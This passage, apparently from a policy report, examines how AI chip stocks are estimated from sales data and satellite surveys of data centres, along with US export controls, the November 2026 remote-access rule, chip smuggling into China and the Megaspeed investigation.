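times as many chips as their revenue suggests. With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, which raises Microsoft's share of the chips to 22% or 23%.

Epoch AI checks estimates of each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue against that buyer's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the estimate to about 13%.

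The estimates for other owners take less arithmetic. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), it uses the capacity of two data centres near Memphis, so part of the sales-based total comes from observing data centres.

The world's AI chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of them. Epoch AI puts the combined share of the five largest US cloud and internet companies at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The percentages for smaller holders in this table are calculated from the world total.

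| Holder, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together | about 9.2 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 (811,000–866,000) | 4% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese buyers, Nvidia chips sold legally | about 400,000 | 2% |
| Chinese buyers, smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 3% (1–8%) |
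| Everyone else, including buyers of Huawei chips | about 3.3 million | 17% |

The range for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, is a 90% interval, and the range for smuggled chips is the one Epoch AI published. CoreWeave's range is narrow because the company is publicly listed and reports its power capacity every quarter. Smugglers report nothing, and the top of their range is more than five times the bottom.

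The last row should worry a government most. It covers the roughly one quarter of all Nvidia compute that belongs to owners Epoch AI doesn't track individually, including dozens of smaller cloud companies. Most smuggled chips appear to pass through server makers and small Asian clouds of this kind. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia has not wrongly credited its biggest customers with chips that went to China. If that assumption is wrong, the best-documented rows of the table could contain errors.

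Bookkeeping errors can also distort these estimates. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. This error was larger than the median estimate of smuggled chips.

Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not be running until months later. The shipments listed in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for the last quarter of 2025 add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If the average chip took a full quarter to install, more than a fifth of the stock estimated from sales at the end of the year was not yet installed. Retired chips also inflate the total, but by much less.

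None of this shows which country a chip is in, since American companies build data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimated location separately, using customs records and domestic production. Its *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

### Counting from buildings

The second method starts with a search for data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database, researchers pick up leads from news, company announcements and other databases, then look for the site in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, backup generators alongside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show cleared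 land and new roofs, but to count the fans on a cooling unit, researchers buy images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the electricity that goes to servers and networking. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products.

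At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Omaha was a good case. Product specifications suggest that true capacity could be half or double the model's figure, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large when it identified the equipment correctly. It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

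Permits provide a check. American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the generators' capacity, the number of buildings and the owner. But companies change their plans after filing, and many countries don't put permits online. Outsiders would also struggle to reproduce the counts by Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and SemiAnalysis sells its competing model privately.

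### From megawatts to chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. In a data centre it needs more than twice as much:

| What the figure includes | Watts per H100 |
|---|---|
| The chip alone | 700 |
| Its share of the server (other processors, memory, networking) | 1,275 |
| Other IT equipment (× 1.14) | 1,454 |
| Cooling and power losses at a large cloud company (× 1.2) | 1,744 |
| Cooling and power losses elsewhere (× 1.4) | 2,035 |

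CoreWeave's accounts support the figures in the middle of this table. During 2024 the company added 197,000 chips, almost all H100s or H200s, and 290 MW of capacity. That is 1,472 watts per chip, about 1% above the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI estimated from server specifications.

A news report of a "100 MW data centre" is ambiguous. If the 100 MW is IT power, the site can run about 69,000 H100s. If it is the power for the whole facility, the number is 57,000 at a large cloud company's efficiency and 49,000 elsewhere.

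The type of chip matters even more. Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, needs about 2,080 watts of IT power, so 100 MW runs only 48,000 of them. Blackwell chips average 2.27 times the speed of an H100, so this equals 109,000 H100s, almost 60% more compute than the same power would give with H100s. Researchers can rarely see which chips are inside, so they usually infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. For this step, the site-based method relies on the sales data.

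Epoch AI ranked these as the five largest AI data centres in late November 2026. The last column is compute divided by power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power, MW | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
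| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site ranks second by power but third by compute. An estimate that assumed it had the same compute per megawatt as Abilene would overstate its compute by more than half.

This list goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024.

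### How large a site can outsiders find?

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute when it launched in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The database now has 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, slightly below the average of the top five, these sites would have about 16 million H100-equivalents.

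The coverage figure can serve as a rough detection rate, but it depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the compute at its sites by the total from its sales data, so any error in the sales total carries over. Its site data mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritise large ones. Most importantly, the owners of these data centres were not hiding them, and many announced their plans to the press.

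Sites below 100 MW are the main gap. Epoch AI warns that its search misses many of them and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. A 100 MW site can run 69,000 H100s, enough for nearly fourteen clusters of 5,000, the size that worries Scher and Thiergart.

One such cluster would be hard to spot by its cooling, because it would need roughly a quarter of the capacity of one cooling tower at Google's Omaha building, where each tower can remove about 30 MW of heat. A satellite analyst who already suspected a site might be able to confirm that the cluster was there, but would have little chance of finding it by searching a whole country.

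Larger sites can also be hard to measure. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips run hotter. That would help outside observers, but a state that wanted to hide a site could still accept a less efficient design.

Governments have better satellites than Epoch AI, and they can ask electricity companies how much power domestic data centres use. But AI data centres use, on average, only 60–80% of their power capacity, so an official who treated average use as full capacity would miss 20–40% of the chips.

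### When the two counts disagree

CoreWeave is a useful test because its accounts allow both methods. At the end of 2025 it had 850 MW of working capacity. Multiplying this by the compute per megawatt at Stargate Abilene gives 734,000 H100-equivalents. Estimating the mix of chips that CoreWeave bought each quarter gives a total of 852,000, of which 781,000 were in operation and the rest were waiting for power. The second total is 16% higher than the first, and the chips waiting for power account for more than half of the difference.

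When more chips have been sold than found, the explanation is usually ordinary. The missing chips may be in transit, in storage, scrapped or in buildings too small to notice. They may also have gone elsewhere. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, for example, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered.

The opposite gap, where a site appears to run more chips than its owner could have bought, is rarer and harder to dismiss. The owner may have an unrecorded supplier or may have installed cooling for servers that haven't arrived, or the analyst may have assumed the wrong chip.

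Some governments may soon be able to make this comparison themselves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s. Those chips would draw 29 MW of IT power at full load and normally average between 17 and 23 MW. If the meter shows 10 MW, a large share of the chips is idle or gone. If it shows 17.5 MW, which is within the normal range, officials cannot tell whether the operator is running all 20,000 chips at 60% of capacity or has sold 5,000 and is running the rest at 80%.

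### Four ways to hold a chip

Both methods have to attach a name to each chip, and there may be several correct ones. At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or part-own the site. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips. OpenAI uses them and owns none of the site, as far as Epoch AI knows. A government might mean any of four things when it asks who holds the chips:

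| Meaning | Who holds the chip | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | The company with title to it | Who can sell it |
| Physical possession | Whoever controls the building and the rack | Who could remove it |
| Beneficial ownership | The people or companies that ultimately own the legal owner | Who profits from it and may control it |
| Remote access | The customer whose programs run on it | Whose AI systems it builds |

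Financing makes it even harder to tell who holds the chips. A technology company may put a data centre into a joint venture with outside investors, as xAI did with Colossus 2, or pledge the chips as security for a loan. Oracle leases most of its buildings and spends its own money mainly on equipment, so its landlord and lenders both have claims on a site that Epoch AI would list under Oracle.

Cloud contracts can also cause the same chips to be counted more than once. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents some of it on to its own customers. If a small cloud owns 10,000 chips and rents them to Microsoft, which rents them to an AI developer, all three companies could truthfully report in a survey that they have 10,000 chips. A government that added up the answers would count 30,000.

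Epoch AI avoids this by crediting every chip to the company that provides the cloud service, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in its ownership data. Its newer dataset on chip users fills part of that gap. It covers five leading American developers but no Chinese ones.

Identifying beneficial owners is a legal problem as much as a factual one, because American rules define ownership differently. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company at least 50% owned by them. Holland & Knight's *BIS Expands Impact Of U.S. Export Controls With 50 Percent Rule* (2025) explains that the rule counts indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of all listed owners. A data centre operator would therefore be covered if two blacklisted companies owned 30% and 25% of it, but not if its only blacklisted shareholder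 owned 49%. It would also be covered if a blacklisted company owned 60% of a holding company that owned 50% of the operator, even though the blacklisted company's economic interest in the operator would be only 30%.

After trade negotiations with China, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The SCALE Act's 10% test would also count investors who are not blacklisted, so a data centre could be classed as Chinese in one official count and foreign in another.

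### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. In October 2023, BIS had barred the export of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. BIS did not expressly say whether this included chips that a data centre in Malaysia rented to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports then soared in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered such rentals, which would make many past contracts illegal.

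How much compute Chinese companies rented is unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, chips owned by companies that don't run clouds, and chips set aside for leading American developers. That leaves about 9 million that customers could rent. If Chinese companies rented 5% of them, they would have had 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the Nvidia compute that China bought legally.

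The interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It was due to take effect on publication, which BIS scheduled for 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, and access through an intermediary.

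At the H100's TPP of about 15,800, the threshold works out as

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ H100s.}$$

The threshold equals only 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at their 4-bit rating of 60,000, which is fewer than three full racks. It also equals 758 H100s, which need about 1.1 MW of IT power. Epoch AI often misses sites smaller than roughly 100 times that size, so BIS could not enforce this threshold with satellites and will depend almost entirely on customer records.

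The rule therefore requires suppliers to get evidence that the data centre checks who its customers are and who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The checks must also go beyond the direct customer, because the rule covers a start-up in Singapore that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

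The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs permission if it begins to provide restricted access after installing them. Operators already providing such access had 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule excludes "commercial recommender systems" such as those used by online shops and social networks, so operators may need to know what a customer does with the chips as well as who the customer is.

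Exporters also need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report to BIS each month. Those reports could become the best official data on chips in the five countries, though they would cover only American owners.

Customer checks would help measure remote access by linking, for example, a rack in Johor to a parent company in Shenzhen, a connection that satellite images and sales ledgers don't show. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks Washington can't know how China uses American compute. But the November rule mostly leaves the records with suppliers and data centres, so BIS would have to collect them and remove the double counting to produce a national figure.

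The threshold also leaves gaps because it applies only to one data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected clouds would stay below the threshold at each one and have 7,000 in total. The company could not easily train one large model on them without linking the sites, but it could use them to serve customers.

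As the law firms describe it, the threshold also measures only computing speed, not how long the chips are used. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds it with 24,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 700 for a year stays within it and gets more than 6 million. A rule meant to limit how much computing China does would need to account for hours of use, as would any useful statistic about remote access.

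### China's stock by both methods

Estimates based on sales put China's stock at between about 1.3 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The low end is the sum of about 400,000 from legal Nvidia sales, 580,000 from Huawei's output up to then, and 290,000 from smuggling, the lowest estimate available. The Huawei figure is based on Epoch AI's count of about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, and assumes that a single-die 910B is half as fast as a 910C. Using the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 raises the total from 1.27 million to 1.64 million.

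These sums leave out Cambricon and other smaller Chinese makers. Epoch AI's own total appears to be higher, since *Geopolitics of AI* describes the median of 660,000 smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. If smuggling was at the top of its range, 1.6 million, the total was 2.9 million. Any error in the Huawei figures would widen this range.

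The evidence from sites is much thinner. The most detailed public example is Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Researchers tracked each building and treated blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers as signs that it was running. One building was operating by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Together they had 170 MW of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 5.5% of the figure for Colossus 2.

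| Method | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, adding up the main sources (end of 2025) | 1.27 million | 1.64 million | 2.6 million |
| Sales, from the smuggled share (end of 2025) | 1.6 million | 2 million | 2.9 million |
| Sites, Horinger only (August 2026) | 58,000 | 81,000 | 113,000 |

The range for Horinger applies Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4. Only one building was running at the end of 2025, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents, or around 1% of the sales-based total. Longer lists of Chinese sites exist, but Federal Reserve staff (2026), working from Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The gap is this large mostly because nobody has published a full survey of China's data centres, so it is not evidence that chips are missing.

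A government could carry out that survey and compare the result with what the sales figures imply. Horinger has about 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, China's chips would need between 2.7 and 6.1 GW of IT power, or 16 to 36 campuses like Horinger. If a thorough survey found 6 GW of AI data centres, the high estimates of smuggling would look much more likely. If it found only 3 GW, those estimates would be hard to defend unless many of the chips were in small sites.

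Across 25 such sites, random errors in reading the cooling equipment would largely cancel, leaving an error of about 7% in the total, but errors that repeat at every site would remain. For its forecast of Horinger's next building, Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks will be occupied, a figure reported for the surrounding district. If Chinese data centres were typically half full, a survey that relied on 76% would overestimate their compute by about 50%.

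## Export licences, smuggling and the gaps in the records

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of China's stock, but they usually start out as ordinary sales, which the companies and governments involved record. Investigators find diversion mainly by comparing these records with each other and with what is actually on site.

### What each record proves

An exporter that wants to sell H200s to a Chinese company applies to BIS for a licence, naming the chips, their value and the end user. Approval proves only that the government allowed a sale. VnExpress reported that BIS said in 2023 that licences generally last four years and that exporters don't fully use many of them.

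TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia has to bring each licensed chip to the United States for inspection and pay the government's 25% as an import duty before re-exporting it to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The detour gets around a legal bar on export taxes. It should also give American customs a record of every licensed chip entering and leaving the country, which they don't get for a server shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

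| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The government allowed a sale | Whether the seller shipped anything |
| Customs entry | Someone declared these goods at a border | Whether the declaration was true, and where the goods went next |
| Invoice | Who agreed to pay | Where the chips are |
| End-user statement | What the buyer promised | Whether the buyer kept the promise |
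| End-use check | What officials saw that day | What happened before and after the visit |

Invoices have caused the most public confusion. In early 2025 Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, which many people took as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia replied that its filings showed where it sent the bill, not the chips, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025). Many customers buy chips through a Singapore office for data centres in the West.

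In November 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters. The change added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings Nvidia attributed to Chinese customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*, although the chips themselves had not moved. Nvidia cautions that customers may use the chips somewhere other than where they are headquartered.

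BIS must now report to Congress each year on licence applications and the date, place and result of end-use checks, according to Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* (2025). The first report is due in August 2026. The requirement covers only blacklisted companies in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, so it leaves out checks on companies in Singapore or Malaysia, where much of the suspected diversion begins.

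### 880,000 approvals and no shipments

Licence records are normally confidential, but a congressional committee can publish them if it decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest". The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records on AI chip sales to China on 19 November 2026. Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, had asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 by 11 May.

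*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) reports that the Chinese internet company Alibaba got permission to buy 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Its rival Tencent got permission to buy all 150,000 it asked for, half from each of two suppliers. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists several more approvals of 75,000 chips, including one for Nvidia to sell to ByteDance. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS capped what each buyer could get from each supplier.

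The records list these orders as "not shipped". Nvidia had aimed to start shipping H200s before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February and expected its initial orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exporters had shipped "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia then took in $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to the end of October, before stopping shipments.

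| What is counted | Number of chips | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | December 2025 to 11 May 2026 |
| Approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to 11 May 2026 |
| Shipped | None | As of May 2026 |
| Shipped | "Very few" | As of 14 July 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia | About 80,000, if each brought in $30,000 | August to October 2026 |
| Installed in China | No published figure | – |

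The $30,000 price is an assumption. At $20,000 a chip, the same revenue would mean 120,000 chips, still only about 14% of the number approved.

The sales-based estimate of China's stock at the end of 2025 was about 1.64 million H100-equivalents. An official who counted approvals as deliveries in May 2026 would have added 880,000 chips, at one H100-equivalent each, and raised the total by more than half, although none of those chips had arrived.

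The requests may also help estimate demand, which is one of the weakest numbers in the SCALE Act's production test. The 3.4 million chips requested are direct evidence of demand, but buyers who expect a cap have a reason to ask for more than they need.

The applications also contain claims that BIS has to check. An article in the conservative outlet RedState, *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), reports that the committee said every application from Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low". The article also cites a *New York Times* investigation that found empty offices at the addresses listed for two companies Nvidia had named as installers. BIS had listed empty offices as a warning sign in its May 2025 guidance to exporters. An empty office doesn't prove smuggling, but it should have prompted more questions before anyone described the risk as low.

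### How investigators find missing chips

As a cheap first test, analysts can use trade statistics to compare one country's recorded exports of servers with another's recorded imports, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Small differences are normal, because import values often include freight and insurance, and goods sent in December may arrive in January. Customs categories are also broad, so an AI server may share a code with much cheaper computers.

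A match at the first border doesn't show that the chips stayed in the country. For that, investigators need to draw up a balance for the importer:

$$G = I - X - C$$

where $I$ is the number of chips imported, $X$ the number that the importer openly sent elsewhere, $C$ the number in its data centres and $G$ the gap to explain.

Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwells. But Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to Crypto News Navigator's account of the same investigation. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, so recent deliveries can't explain much of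 the gap.

US officials had also noticed that Megaspeed's imports were too large for the data centres it had disclosed, Tom's Hardware reports. Power figures allow a rough version of that check. Suppose that half of the 136,000 chips were B200s and the rest H100s. With the watts per chip used earlier for data centres, they would need

$$68{,}000 \times 2{,}080 \text{ W} + 68{,}000 \times 1{,}454 \text{ W} \approx 240 \text{ MW.}$$

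One of Megaspeed's landlords, the Bain Capital data centre company BDC, had set aside 68.4 MW for it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). That would power about 28% of the chips. Megaspeed had other sites, so this doesn't prove that anything was missing, but it gives an investigator reason to ask where the other 170 MW of capacity was.

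American agents sometimes hide location trackers in shipments that already look suspicious. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that they were doing this with AI chips, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. American investigators have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. People in the supply chain told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers.

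A tracker can provide strong evidence against a particular smuggler, but it is little use for estimating how much is smuggled in total. Agents choose to track shipments that look suspicious, so if 30 of 100 tracked shipments ended up in China, that wouldn't mean 30% of all shipments do. A tracker also can't follow a chip that someone takes out of the server and sends elsewhere.

Investigators can sometimes use a serial number to trace hardware back from its destination. In November 2026 Bloomberg found a loan filing in which a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a server rack in a Shanghai data centre as collateral. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how reporters entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and matched it to a GB300 NVL72, a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte that holds 72 Blackwell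 chips. Exporters have never been allowed to ship such a rack to China without a US licence.

Gigabyte first declined to name the buyer. It later matched the serial numbers to equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but couldn't establish how the equipment had reached China, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*, a Russian report. Gigabyte could trace the sale because it had kept its own list. A borrower could in principle copy a serial number from another rack, but the filing still gave investigators a starting point that no export record had provided.

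### How many chips have smugglers moved?

In the best-known estimate, published in 2025, CNAS put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Estimates like this have to extrapolate from public cases, and nobody knows what share of smuggling those cases represent. If public cases involved 20,000 chips, for example, the total would be 40,000 if half of all smuggling becomes public and 400,000 if only a twentieth does.

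The *Financial Times* took a narrower approach and added up deals it could document through sales contracts, company records and people with direct knowledge of them. It found that $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, according to Bong Shomoy's *মার্কিন নিষেধাজ্ঞা সত্ত্বেও চীনে এনভিডিয়া এআই চিপস $ 1 বিলিয়ন বিক্রি হয়েছিল*, a Bengali summary.

The customs figures for Megaspeed imply a price of about $34,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 30,000 chips, or almost 120,000 a year if the trade continued at the same pace. The true number could be lower, since black-market buyers probably paid more per chip, or higher, since reporters can't have found every deal. The annual figure is roughly similar to CNAS's central estimate for the year before.

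Epoch AI's later median of 660,000 H100-equivalents isn't directly comparable, because it covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025 and measures computing power instead of counting chips. If smugglers moved 140,000 Hopper chips in 2024 and very few earlier, the remaining 520,000 H100-equivalents would amount to about 230,000 Blackwells in 2025. The two medians can both be right only if smuggling grew considerably or began well before 2024.

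Nvidia has consistently played down the smuggling of its chips. In 2025 it told the *Financial Times* that it had no evidence of diversion and that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it serviced only authorised products. In December 2025 it said it did not see widespread smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once argued that Blackwell racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kg, were too big to smuggle.

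The servicing argument is somewhat persuasive, since a large cluster needs spare parts and software support. But the Shanghai filings suggest that at least some buyers were willing to do without Nvidia's help. Nvidia's "no evidence" statement is also a weak assurance, because the company sells mostly through server makers and often doesn't deal with the final customer. Its position changed in November 2026, when it announced a committee to oversee export compliance and then said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use software that can report where their chips are.

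### Megaspeed, from suspicion to the Entity List

The US government blacklisted Megaspeed more than two years after it began investigating the company. Much of the official chronology comes from a joint statement the Commerce and Justice Departments issued on 16 November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) goes through step by step. Other events are known only from press reports.

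| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Megaspeed splits off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company | Press reports |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after spotting suspicious activity | Joint statement |
| September 2024 | A BIS official visits Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and finds Nvidia equipment still in boxes | Unnamed sources |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
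| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| October 2025 | The *New York Times* reports on Megaspeed's $2 billion of Nvidia purchases and the suspicion of diversion | Published investigation |
| February 2026 | BDC tells its lenders that another company has taken over Megaspeed's 68.4 MW | Unnamed sources |
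| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List | Official decision |

The September 2024 visit shows that an end-use check can fail to establish whether chips are being diverted. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that officials worried Megaspeed might send the boxed equipment elsewhere once the inspectors left. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. The boxes could have had an innocent explanation, because new equipment often stays boxed while a data centre waits for power.

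Megaspeed denies the central allegation, that it sent restricted chips to China, and says it complies with US export controls. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) describes a statement in which the company said it had cooperated with BIS's inspections and hired an American law firm to count its chips. A full count, checked against the serial numbers of the 136,000 imports, could largely settle the question. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

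Renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia is different from smuggling chips into China. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba this way, and Nvidia and others regarded it as legal at the time. BIS later claimed that its 2023 rule had always covered such rentals. That could change their legal status, but it wouldn't mean that Megaspeed had moved any chips to China.

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a Chinese company founded by Alice Huang had obtained smuggled Nvidia chips for a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed. The Blackwell rack in the loan filing was at a Shanghai site tied to both. The opening of the first report, as Mohan describes it, doesn't say whether Huang had any part in obtaining the chips, and the second report doesn't establish how the rack got there.

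The *New York Times* reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials also suspected Alice Huang of working for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department has not confirmed it. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, acknowledged an affair with her in November. This raised enforcement questions about whether Nvidia had properly vetted a major customer and whether it had influenced the investigation.

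Lau and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, write that Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents who had been investigating Megaspeed for months, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The lawyers' contact didn't necessarily cause the transfer, since Justice would normally lead a criminal case. House Democrats have opened an inquiry.

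The documented delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is serious even without that allegation. *Megablacklisted* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported blacklisting the company "for months". The Commerce Department makes the final decision, and it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025.

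Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia, so it couldn't replace an Entity List decision, which binds every supplier of the goods it covers. Megaspeed's customs records show another batch of Blackwells arriving in autumn 2025, months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Those chips may have come from server makers or distributors that already had them. IBTimes UK reports that Aivres, a Californian server maker with a Chinese parent, shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to recipients in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, between April 2024 and February 2026. The records don't show that any of it went on to China.

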